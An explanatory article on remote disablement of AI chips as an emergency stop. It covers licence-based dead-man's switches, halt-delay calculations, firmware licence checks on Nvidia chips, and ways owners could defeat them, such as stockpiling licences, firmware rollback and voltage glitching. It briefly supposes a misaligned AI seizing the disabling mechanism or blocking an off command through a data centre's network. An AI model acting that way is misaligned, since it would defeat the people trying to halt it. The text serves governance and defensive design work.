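# Remote disablement of AI accelerators as an emergency stop

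## What a chip-level emergency stop is

A chip-level emergency stop is a mechanism in an AI chip, or in the low-level software that controls it, that would let an outside party halt the chip in a crisis. Its proponents have in mind a crisis in which an AI system turns out to be dangerous and the computers that train or run it have to stop, whether or not their owners agree. In the version that has drawn the most attention, each chip works only while it holds a current permit from an outside authority, and the authority halts the chips by issuing no more permits. There is no public evidence that AI chips now in use have such a stop, so anyone judging the idea has to rely mostly on design studies, experience with related devices and arithmetic.

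### Why the chips are a point of control

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI requires, such as Nvidia's H100. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training and using it both consist mainly of multiplying and adding grids of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

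Even so, one accelerator is far too slow for the largest jobs. Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which a White House order of October 2023 required developers to report a training run. An H100 has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years. Twenty-five thousand chips, wired together to keep exchanging intermediate results, would need about 116 days. Demand on this scale is recent. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), the computing power behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the preceding 13 years.

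This dependence makes hardware attractive to regulators. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted chips with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost effortlessly, and the copies are very hard to take back. A chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. Thousands of chips in one place draw enough electricity to be hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones.

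The same authors identify weaknesses in the argument. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and a dollar buys more operations. Training may become easier to spread over several smaller sites. Some specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, never needed frontier-scale computing power. Control through chips is therefore strongest over the most capable general models at any given time, and control over any fixed level of capability weakens over the years.

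Governments already control who may buy advanced chips. That control largely ends at the sale, after which the owner can transfer the chip or put it to a new use. A stop inside the chip would extend control over the chip's whole working life.

### How a chip can check a permit

Firmware is software stored on a device that starts the device and controls its basic functions. It runs before any program the owner loads, so a check in the firmware applies to every job the chip is given. The obvious way to evade the check is to replace the firmware with a version that lacks it. Chipmakers guard against this with digital signatures.

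A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the message hasn't changed since it was signed. The public key can't produce signatures, so a manufacturer can safely put it in every chip. Signatures are commonly used for secure boot, in which the manufacturer signs its firmware and the chip starts only if the signature is valid.

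Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a signed licence for a limited amount of use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the licence as a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number to prevent reuse and sets how much work the chip may do. The licensing authority, which might be a regulator, a company or a group of states, signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware checks the signature with the public key. The scheme is called "offline" because the licence need not arrive over a live connection. Owners of chips cut off from outside networks could email the chips' identity numbers to the authority and load the licences by hand.

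A chip can also report on itself to a distant party, a technique called remote attestation. The report includes which firmware the chip is running, and the chip signs it with its own private key. The chipmaker keeps a record of each device's public key, so the distant party can confirm which chip produced the report. That party can first send a nonce, a number used once, which the chip must include so that nobody can present an old report as new. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Google already uses features of this kind to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. For an emergency stop, attestation would show the licensing authority which chips have the licence check installed, but it would not halt any of them.

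### Four things that people call a kill switch

In news reports and political debate, "kill switch" refers to at least four different controls, and an argument for or against one often fails for another.

A developer can shut down its own model by ending the programs that run it or cutting off customers' access, which leaves the chips free for other work. A bipartisan bill reported in July 2026 would let the US Department of Homeland Security order this kind of shutdown, or throttling, for models that cost $100 million or more to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Nvidia's Sentry is called a hardware "kill switch" in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026), but it also targets a model rather than the chips. When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) crosses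 a security boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds. Shutting down a model works only on copies that the developer or its customers control, so it can't stop a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

The operator of a data centre can cut the power without any special chip, but this stops every machine on the circuit, including those doing harmless work. An authority that wants the power off has to know where the sites are and persuade or compel the operator of each one. The chips work as before once they have power again, whether at the same site or in another building.

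Location verification reports roughly where a chip is, but does not shut it down. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips will have to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The company has also made membership of its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The research literature distinguishes between locating chips and stopping them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), for example, treats location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. Public debate tends to merge the two functions. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column of November 2026, Sharma called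 remote killing a "superpower" of telemetry, the stream of measurements that a chip reports about itself, but then conceded that telemetry alone does not shut a chip down. Location verification could contribute to a shutdown indirectly, since a licensing authority might refuse a licence to a chip that reports from the wrong country, and that refusal would stop the chip.

A chip-level emergency stop is a feature that stops the chip itself when someone other than its owner decides to. This excludes functions such as automatic shutdown when a chip overheats, because no regulator or other outside party makes that decision. Because the stop acts on the processor, it would halt any model running there, including a stolen one. It would also halt any other work sharing the processor, such as a weather forecast or a hospital system.

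A "backdoor" is a hidden way into a device that its owner neither knows of nor agreed to. CNAS maintained that licences on chips require neither backdoors nor secret monitoring. By this definition that is correct, provided the buyer knows about the licence check and accepts it with the purchase. But an openly declared stop still gives an outsider power over the buyer's equipment, and disclosing it in the sales contract would not protect the buyer from an attacker who took over that power.

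### From export control to emergency use

The idea began as a tool of trade policy. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips. It later asked for proposals for technical mechanisms to support the rules. Three publications describing such mechanisms appeared within six weeks at the start of 2024.

Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote the first, *Secure, Governable Chips*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that export controls were hard to enforce against smugglers and so broad that they hurt American firms. They proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module could make the chip's operation depend on a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. It could disable a chip that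 someone had acquired in breach of export rules, or one whose user refused a legally required check. It would later help enforce international agreements on AI training. The report's summary mentions emergencies only in general terms, saying that the mechanisms, once installed, would permit "rapid and flexible responses to new developments and threats".

Ten days later RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues on what they called hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. According to its subtitle, the paper's purpose is to find technical solutions that would exempt products from two categories of export control, which cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Some buyers who are barred from getting these chips might then be allowed ones with the right safeguards. The abstract, reproduced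 in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers the export-control aims that the mechanisms could support, the attacks that might defeat them and the possible protections.

In February 2024, Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, several universities and a number of research institutes wrote that where AI systems pose catastrophic risks, regulators might benefit from being able to disable chips whose operators break the rules. However, the case they worked through was again export control. A small additional processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, which the regulator would renew from time to time. If the certificate expired, the chip would stop or slow down.

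They also warned that malicious actors or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could turn the disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure. This might cause large financial losses or endanger human life. They concluded that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only for a narrow set of uses. The section was not a joint recommendation, since they differed widely over which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

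In April 2024, Petrie turned offline licensing, which he credited to the CNAS and RAND papers, into a specific design for a firmware update. His title and objectives still concerned export controls, but he also described an emergency use. If a frontier system showed very dangerous capabilities, regulators could withhold all licences, and the chips would stop as their allowances ran out. Two 2025 papers gave emergencies more prominence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presented offline licensing as a "pause button" with which governments or an international body could halt large-scale AI development after the chips were in use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a sequel to Petrie's paper, proposed building thousands of small locks into each future chip. It gave as one motive the discovery that a typical way of developing AI leads to power-seeking systems able to develop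 bioweapons.

An emergency stop is harder to build than an export-control lock. An export-control lock has to disable chips that have reached the wrong owner, and it can work slowly, because a smuggled chip is a bad buy even if it runs for a month before it stops. An emergency stop has to work on chips whose owners bought them lawfully and hold valid licences, perhaps with more in reserve, and it has to work before the harm is done. Petrie's first objective was to be unobtrusive to approved owners. That does little to weaken export control, but in an emergency the approved owners may be running the dangerous system, and any convenience they are given, such as a generous allowance, lengthens the time before their chips stop. The 2024 studies are therefore better evidence that a chip can contain a licence check than that the check would halt AI quickly.

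### The position in December 2026

CNAS found in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for an emergency stop, and Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has the ones his design needs most. The main gap is protection against an owner who has physical access to the chip and the resources to attack it. Most commercial security features are not designed to withstand such an attack, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of dedicated work to close the gap.

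Sharma knew of no widely documented case in which a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel had publicly acknowledged remotely disabling deployed commercial chips over an export-control violation. This is consistent with Nvidia's public rejection of kill switches in 2025. Sharma also says the industry discloses little on the subject, so an undisclosed capability could exist, but an emergency plan cannot rely on one that no manufacturer admits to having.

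Developers that need to halt a system today do it in software, by stopping the model or withdrawing access to it. Cloud companies can act one level lower because, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out, many already run software that enforces rules across a data centre. Both methods work only if the company running the machines is willing to act and still controls them.

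## Choosing between an off command and a licence that expires

An authority can stop a chip by sending it an off command, or it can arrange in advance for the chip to stop unless its permission to run keeps being renewed. Offline licensing takes the second approach, known as a dead-man's switch, so in a crisis the authority can let the licence expire without having to reach the chip.

An off command would be a short signed message that a chip on a working network could receive and act on within seconds or minutes. But a chip that receives no message keeps running, so an owner could evade the command by filtering it out or unplugging the network cable. The command would also fail to reach some law-abiding owners' chips. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, many frontier developers want to protect their systems by measures such as disconnecting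 them from outside networks.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie chose the dead-man's switch because he saw no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Under a dead-man's switch, an owner who blocks messages also blocks the next licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement.

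A chip could also enforce fixed rules without any message from outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes between enforcement by a rule set, which binds all users in the same predictable way, and discretionary enforcement, which lets some party shut down particular devices more or less at will. Fixed rules can only stop uses that their writers foresaw, so an emergency stop, which is meant for unforeseen dangers, needs discretionary enforcement.

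### How long the halt takes

The drawback of a dead-man's switch is delay, because chips keep running on the licences they already have. The delay depends mainly on the licence period *T*, which is how long one licence lets a chip run in normal use, and on the number *s* of unused licences that each chip holds in reserve. Suppose that every chip runs continuously and that renewals are spread evenly over time, so that at any moment a chip is equally likely to be at any stage of its current licence.

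The authority now stops issuing licences. A chip with time *u* left on its current licence will run for *u* + *sT*, where *u* is anything from zero to *T*. No chip stops before *sT*. From then on, the share still running falls in a straight line:

share running at time *t* = (*s* + 1) − *t*/*T*, for *t* between *sT* and (*s* + 1)*T*

The last chip stops at (*s* + 1)*T*, which is the halt delay excluding any time the authority needs to carry out its decision.

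| Licence period | Unused licences held | First chips stop | Half have stopped | All have stopped | Share stopped by a two-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | at once | 12 hours | 24 hours | all |
| 1 day | 3 | 3 days | 3.5 days | 4 days | none |
| 3 days | 1 | 3 days | 4.5 days | 6 days | none |
| 7 days | 0 | at once | 3.5 days | 7 days | 29% |
| 7 days | 3 | 21 days | 24.5 days | 28 days | none |

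These figures are calculated, and there is no measured halt to compare them against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies both embedded off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

Expiring licences would disrupt a large training run well before the last chip stopped. If 25,000 chips had daily licences and no reserves, one would stop every three and a half seconds on average. The operator could restart the job from a saved copy on the remaining chips, but would soon have to do so again. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the operator could move the model to whichever chips had the most time left. A dangerous model already in use could therefore keep running for the full (*s* + 1)*T*.

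The assumption that renewals are spread evenly can also fail. If the authority allowed it, owners who expected a halt might renew early, and most chips would then stop near the end of the licence period rather than steadily through it. The maximum delay would be the same, provided the authority never let a chip hold more than its usual reserve.

### Why a quick halt makes outages worse

An accidental outage stops the same share of chips as a deliberate halt of the same length. With daily licences and none stored, six hours without the service stops a quarter of the chips. With weekly licences and three stored, the service could be down for three weeks before any chip stopped. The cause could be a failed server, a cut cable or, if several parties have to approve each licence, one party not answering. Ansari listed this last problem as unsolved for schemes in which several parties must sign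 before a training run.

The design's central trade-off is that *sT* is both the longest outage that every chip can survive and the time that must pass before a deliberate halt stops anything. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, Petrie recommended licences valid for a period such as days, so that operators would have time to restore contact by satellite link or carry storage devices to the site. That is sensible protection against a network failure, but each extra day of protection delays an emergency halt by about a day. In his 2024 paper, Petrie had said that regulators could choose the number of licences per chip to spare owners paperwork while still being able to halt chips in an emergency, but he did not specify that number.

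For a given outage tolerance, a larger reserve of shorter licences always completes the halt sooner, though never before the tolerance has run out. Suppose designers want every chip to survive a three-day outage. They could give each chip one three-day licence in reserve, which brings a full halt after six days, or three one-day licences, which shorten that to four.

Shorter licences are harder to implement. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip has to record which licences it has used. He suggested using spare one-time fuses for this, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with a hundred fuses would need licences lasting 18 days on average to cover five years of service. Daily licences would need more than 1,800 fuses. The firmware could avoid this limit by requesting fresh authorisation each time instead of relying on a local record, but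 this makes the system more complex.

The authority also has to sign more often. To check that his random numbers would not repeat, Petrie assumed a million chips, a thousand security blocks on each and two licences per block per day. That comes to about 23,000 signatures a second, so machines would have to sign without a person approving each licence.

Slowing the chips rather than stopping them can also make outages less harmful. RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari described it, cuts a chip to 1 per cent of its computing performance when the licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also favours throttling, arguing that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. After a mistaken halt, slowed chips might still let operators save their data and shut down in an orderly way. But 10,000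 chips at 1 per cent still do the work of 100 at full speed. The slowdown would cripple a large training run, but the remaining capacity might be enough to keep a finished model working.

### Adding an off command

A chip could have both controls, though Petrie's 2025 design includes no off command. With both, licences could last long enough to cover a server outage, and the authority would use the off command in an emergency. This would ease the trade-off for chips that stay connected, because a broken server would not send an off command.

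Suppose each of a million chips runs on a one-week licence and holds three more in reserve, and an off command reaches 90 per cent of the chips. Those 900,000 stop within minutes. The other 100,000 all run for at least three more weeks, and the last stops after four. They would not be a random tenth, because an owner determined to continue would block the command channel, as might an AI system that had gained control of the data centre's network. An owner who leaves the channel open would probably also switch off when asked.

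The command would therefore save the most time with owners who are willing but slow, or who have lost control of their own software while the chips are still reachable. It would do little for the hardest cases, and using it to justify longer licences would make those cases worse. A combined design is safer if the licence period is short enough to work without the command. The command also adds a risk, because an attacker who stole its key could stop every connected chip at once. An attacker who only knocked out the licensing service would leave operators the time *sT* to repair it.

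### Counting work or counting days

The licences discussed so far expire after a set time. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a regulator could issue a licence either for a period or for an amount of computing. The two are equivalent only while a chip runs continuously at a steady speed.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, where a cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. He gave no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the licence would last about 6.8 days. At 1.2 GHz it would last about 9.6 days. An owner could therefore make the licence last longer by slowing the chip, but the chip would do no more work in total.

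He chose clock cycles because they track time in use more closely than the alternatives and because every AI chip can count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. Other possible measures include energy used, multiplications performed and data moved to and from memory. These track particular kinds of work more closely, but a regulator that only wants to switch chips on or off needs this detail less.

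A licence that limits how long a chip can run, rather than expiring on a fixed date, does not set a date by which all chips stop. Suppose a halt is ordered when an owner has 10,000 chips and one unused licence for each, good for a week of running. Running all the chips at once would use up the licences in a week, but running 100 at a time would make them last 100 weeks. The total amount of computing is the same, and the limit would still ruin a large training run, but a model that needs only 100 chips could keep running for nearly two years. The formula for the halt delay therefore gives a firm deadline only if licences expire on a fixed date.

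A licence that expires on a set date needs a clock that keeps correct time when the chip is off and that the owner can't alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the desired features of a small supervising processor attached to each accelerator. The clock would also need protection, because an attacker might slow it by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that a chip could respond to suspicious readings by deleting its licensing keys.

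In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that is switched off loses whatever remains of its current licence, but any unused licences stay in permanent memory and it can start the next one when power returns. In his 2025 design, the chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers up. Each new licence must match a fresh nonce from the chip, so the chip can't restart without contacting the authority.

Under that second arrangement, the authority could halt chips faster at sites it can find by withholding new licences and having the electricity cut. The chips would not resume when the power came back or when someone moved them to another building. However, an ordinary power failure during a licensing outage would have the same effect. The days of tolerance that Petrie recommended would protect only chips that kept their power.

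A chip could instead store its remaining allowance while the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes counters that can only go up and survive a loss of power. Since constant writing would wear out the permanent memory, the chip might save the count once an hour and use a small store of charge to save it once more as the power fails. This would spare owners from losing part of a licence at every restart, but it would also mean that cutting the power no longer uses up the allowance.

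### Stopping owners from saving up licences

The authority controls the number of licences in reserve only if owners use the ones they receive. Petrie pointed out that owners could instead save licences and keep their chips running after approvals stopped. Suppose the authority sends each chip one of his example licences every week, but the owner runs the chips only half the time. After a year, each chip has about 26 unused licences, enough for almost six months of continuous running. The authority may believe it can halt the chips within a week or two, and would learn otherwise only in an emergency.

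Petrie's remedy relies on remote attestation. Before issuing more licences, the regulator would require a signed report from the chip showing that it had used the earlier ones. An owner with idle chips would get no new licences until the chips had used the old ones, so the reserve could not grow beyond the number the regulator had chosen. Loading a licence early to obtain the proof would not help, because the chip starts a new licence only when the last one runs out or when it restarts, and a restart discards any time left on the old licence.

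He rated this kind of attestation as moderately important, below protection against altered firmware and reused licences. That ranking suits export control, where slow results are acceptable. In an emergency stop, the size of the licence stockpile determines how long the halt is delayed, so proof of use should rank among the essential features.

In the 2025 design, an owner can't stockpile licences because each one is issued for a particular nonce. But every valid licence adds to the chip's allowance, so an owner might build up a large one through repeated requests while the chip stays powered. To prevent this, the authority would have to limit how often it signed licences for each chip, or the designers would have to cap the allowance in the circuit.

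Proof of use also lets the owner keep the permitted reserve of licences, which could still run a few chips in turn. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests setting a date after which a chip will not activate a licence, again using a real-time clock. A licence held back for a switched-off chip would then become unusable on a known day.

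## Adding the licence check to existing chips through firmware

Expiring licences need a licence check on every chip, and new hardware takes years to design and manufacture. Changing the firmware on existing chips would be quicker. In 2024, Petrie described the simplest licence check that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, without tying the design to one company's product. He called it a "somewhat opinionated best guess" about how to get licensing working soon.

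### From power-on to halt

After secure boot has confirmed that the firmware is genuine, the design works as follows:

1. The firmware searches the chip's permanent memory for a valid, unused licence.
2. If it finds none, the chip reports an error, requests more licences and does no computing until a valid one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence's number as used.
4. It adds the licence's allowance to a meter, and the owner can use the chip normally.
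5. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and the search starts again.

A licence must pass four checks. The device identity in the file must match the chip's own, or an owner could copy one licence onto thousands of chips. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used. The allowance must be a reasonable value (not negative, for example). The signature must be valid for the file's contents under the regulator's public key.

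The rule about licence numbers means the chip has to remember only the number of the last licence it used, rather than a list of them all. If that number was 41, the chip will accept licence 42 but reject a second copy of 41. It will also reject licence 40, even if the owner never used it, so owners have to load licences in order.

The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware file, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. An owner who substituted a different key to sign their own licences would invalidate that signature, and the chip would not start. The manufacturer's signing key is as sensitive as the regulator's, because anyone who had it could approve firmware with no licence check.

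The chip records the licence in step 3 before it credits the allowance in step 4. If it did these in the reverse order, an owner might cut the power between the two steps and load the same licence again.

### The hardware features it needs

Signature checks alone can't stop someone from reinstalling firmware that predates the licence check, because every version the manufacturer has signed still passes. Rollback protection prevents this with a minimum version number that can only increase, which Petrie called a ratchet. If the licence check arrives in version 20 and the minimum is raised to 20, the chip rejects version 19 despite its valid signature.

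*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security of Nvidia's H100 from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes how the chip starts up. The driver, a program on the host computer, sends the chip several pieces of firmware, and a security processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on each one before it runs. Whoever controls the host can therefore choose which signed version to send, and only a version check on the chip would stop an old one.

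The chip also needs permanent memory that an owner can't easily alter, to hold the record of used licences. Ordinary flash memory is usually easy to rewrite. Even if the record were signed, an owner could copy it before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards with its signature still valid. Petrie therefore preferred to store the record in the chip's spare one-time fuses, using the same kind of one-way counter that holds the ratchet.

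A unique device identity prevents owners from sharing licences between chips. A chip without one could generate a random number and store it in the protected memory, provided the owner could read the number when applying for licences.

Besides remote attestation, Petrie gave medium importance to evidence of physical tampering and to several meters that the chip can compare. If the meters disagreed, the chip would have to respond in a way that penalises the owner, such as discarding the rest of the licence.

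He left two problems largely to whoever builds the system. An owner might run work that avoids the meter check, or might disable the halt itself. For the first, he suggested attaching the check to operations the chip must perform often. For the second, he said only that the defence would depend on the implementation. This is a serious gap, because an emergency stop depends entirely on the halt.

### What Nvidia's documents establish

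Petrie's evidence about the H100 came from Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip, the H100 NVL. The brief describes a component called the CEC, which authenticates the firmware before the GPU (graphics processing unit, Nvidia's term for its accelerators) can start. The CEC also provides rollback protection, which blocks older versions of the firmware. This requires a safe place to store the minimum version number, so Petrie inferred that the H100 has protected permanent memory and, with it, every feature he had rated highly important. He could not establish how much of the memory was free for recording licences. He also could not judge how complex the new firmware would be, because the relevant details of the chip's architecture are not public.

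The passage is evidence about starting the chip, and doesn't show that firmware could meter a running job and stop it in a way the owner couldn't avoid. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions and memory accesses, and RAND suggested that designers could add a licensed maximum to them, according to Ansari. But he considered this the weakest approach against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them.

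Later documents support other parts of Petrie's inference. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper for Nvidia by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), states that the GPU runs only firmware signed by the company and that hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. Nvidia also burns an identity key into each GPU during manufacture. Gu and colleagues describe this key as unique and unchangeable, and report that only one processor inside the GPU can read it.

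Chips in use have also received a one-way update. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of the company's secure mode that downgrading one firmware package from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". A licensing update would need the same restriction, though "not supported" does not prove that the chip would reject the older version.

Nvidia developed many of these features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company operating the machine. A licence check similarly needs protection from the chip's owner, so some of the same defences apply. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's system addresses threats including software attacks, basic physical attacks and attempts to restore old software. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which an owner with enough money and time could attempt on a licensed chip.

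### Older and newer generations

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came between Ampere and Blackwell. Nvidia says that by the Ampere generation, its chips could revoke old firmware and had some protection against deliberately induced faults. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust, a component that checks the others and that they all rely on.

Hopper and Blackwell also start up differently from Ampere, which needs the driver to guide it through several stages. They have a dedicated security processor that starts from unalterable memory as soon as the power comes on and then authenticates the next piece of firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. A licence check would therefore have a more secure foundation on Blackwell chips and Hopper chips such as the H100 than on Ampere chips. Blackwell can also encrypt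 data passing between chips, but this protects privacy and would do little to enforce a licence.

The same documentation describes settings that software can change without new firmware, such as whether confidential computing is on. If the licence check were one of these settings, an owner might turn it off without defeating secure boot. To prevent this, the check would have to be a fixed part of the firmware or have its own protection.

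### The 2024 estimates and the missing prototype

Petrie gave rough estimates in April 2024. A firmware-only proof of concept might take three months to develop, and a sturdier version six. In the best case, the update could be on new and previously sold chips within 12 months. More secure hardware could follow in two to four years and use the same licence format, so regulators could keep their approval process. He cautioned that development time was hard to estimate without more information about the chips.

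In that best case, the update would have arrived by April 2025, but there is no public evidence that anyone has built it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, published in May 2025, calls research on licensing in AI hardware "currently nascent". In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware-enforced licensing "requires R&D", the same as off-switches. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie still called firmware the fastest option, but warned that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure could defeat it.

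His estimates could still be right, because no company with the necessary access is known to have tried. Outside researchers can't simply load a prototype onto an H100, since the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Much of the design is also secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what some of the internal processors do from patents and from messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. Researchers could build a demonstration on more open hardware, but it would reveal little about how long Nvidia would need.

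Ansari's ratings give some support to a quick but limited version. He considered licensing built on existing commercial security features a "near-term" prospect, needing engineering but no fundamental research. A version able to resist a hostile state would still need research. RAND also saw a commercial parallel in Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain processor features by licence. But Intel's customers have a reason to cooperate because they gain features, whereas owners who install Petrie's update accept a restriction on chips that already work.

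### Getting the update onto chips already sold

The manufacturer could install the licensing firmware on new chips at the factory and set the ratchet so that older versions would not run. Chips already in use would need an update, and their owners would have to cooperate.

Installing the update should be manageable in a large data centre. Nvidia's product brief (2024) lists secure "out-of-band" firmware updates, which travel over a management channel separate from the server's main software. Technicians could use this channel to update many machines remotely. But the site's operator normally controls it, so a regulator could not use it to install the update on an unwilling owner's chips.

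Petrie preferred a law requiring owners to install the update, if governments could pass one. Such a law would directly bind only owners within the government's jurisdiction. Failing that, he suggested that the US government make the update a condition of keeping the "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, which some buyers had under the US export rules in force when he wrote. Manufacturers could also make the update a condition of the warranty.

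Export status matters only to owners who plan to buy more chips, and a warranty only to those who still have one. Both would put most pressure on large companies that buy regularly and need support, and little on someone with smuggled chips or a second-hand machine out of warranty. Reaching the large companies would still do a good deal for an emergency stop, since, as Petrie noted, they own most AI chips. But it would miss an unknown number of other chips, and all the updates would have to be installed before the crisis, because an owner determined to keep a dangerous system running would be unlikely to install one during it.

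The regulator could use remote attestation to verify that an owner had complied, provided that the chip reported its ratchet value as well as its firmware version. Otherwise, an owner could install the new firmware, obtain the report and then reinstall the old version. Petrie did not know whether existing reports included the ratchet value, but hoped that manufacturers could add it if not.

The report can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract keys stored on a chip. An owner who did this could sign a false report. Attestation also depends on the regulator knowing which chips to ask about, since a chip it has no record of would not show up as missing.

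### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted a product through drivers and firmware before. In February 2021 it wanted its new GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card to go to gamers rather than to people mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded users for running repetitive calculations. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the card's drivers would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. A spokesman added that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit, according to *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* (Tom's Hardware).

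Nvidia confirmed that the limit applied only to the new card and not to cards it had already sold, even when they ran the same new driver, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported. The magazine thought slowing those older cards would have been unfair to buyers and possibly a legal risk. The episode is therefore a precedent for selling chips with a restriction built in, but not for imposing one on chips that people already own, which is the harder part of Petrie's plan.

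The card went on sale on 25 February. By 15 March, journalists had verified that users could bypass the limit, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). The bypass came from a driver that Nvidia itself had published for developers, which contained internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Signature checks did not block the driver because Nvidia had signed it, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* pointed out. Nvidia took the driver off its website, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, but could not recall copies already downloaded.

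Petrie expected licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limit, because a licence check doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. That is probably right, but the mining limit failed because of a mistaken release, and licensing firmware would face the same risk.

Suppose a manufacturer signed and released version 25 of its firmware with the licence check missing. Any chip with its ratchet at 25 or below would accept it. The manufacturer could correct the mistake in version 26 and raise the ratchet, but only on chips whose owners installed the new version. Petrie warned that other owners could keep using the faulty version indefinitely. The authority couldn't pressure them by withholding licences, because their chips would no longer need any.

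He therefore wanted every version tested thoroughly before release. He argued that independent auditors and researchers should take part, because a chipmaker might put low cost and its customers' convenience first. He also proposed paying researchers who found flaws and reported them privately. Chipmakers would cover these payments if the law allowed, which would give them a financial reason to get the firmware right.

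## Building the off-switch into new chips

A licence check in firmware depends on a single decision during secure boot, when the chip checks the firmware's signature. An owner with physical access to the chip can interfere with that decision. The most common method, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is voltage glitching. The attacker loads firmware with the licence check removed, then disturbs the power supply exactly when the chip is checking the signature. On an unprotected chip, the altered firmware can pass the signature check and run. Designers can make the chip repeat the signature check, but an attacker can keep trying, and a method that works on one chip will probably work on others of the same model.

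In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposed moving the check into the circuits of future chips and copying it thousands of times. Each copy, which he called a security block, controls a small operation that the chip needs. An attacker, who normally has to succeed only once, would have to defeat block after block without damaging the circuits around them.

### How a security block works

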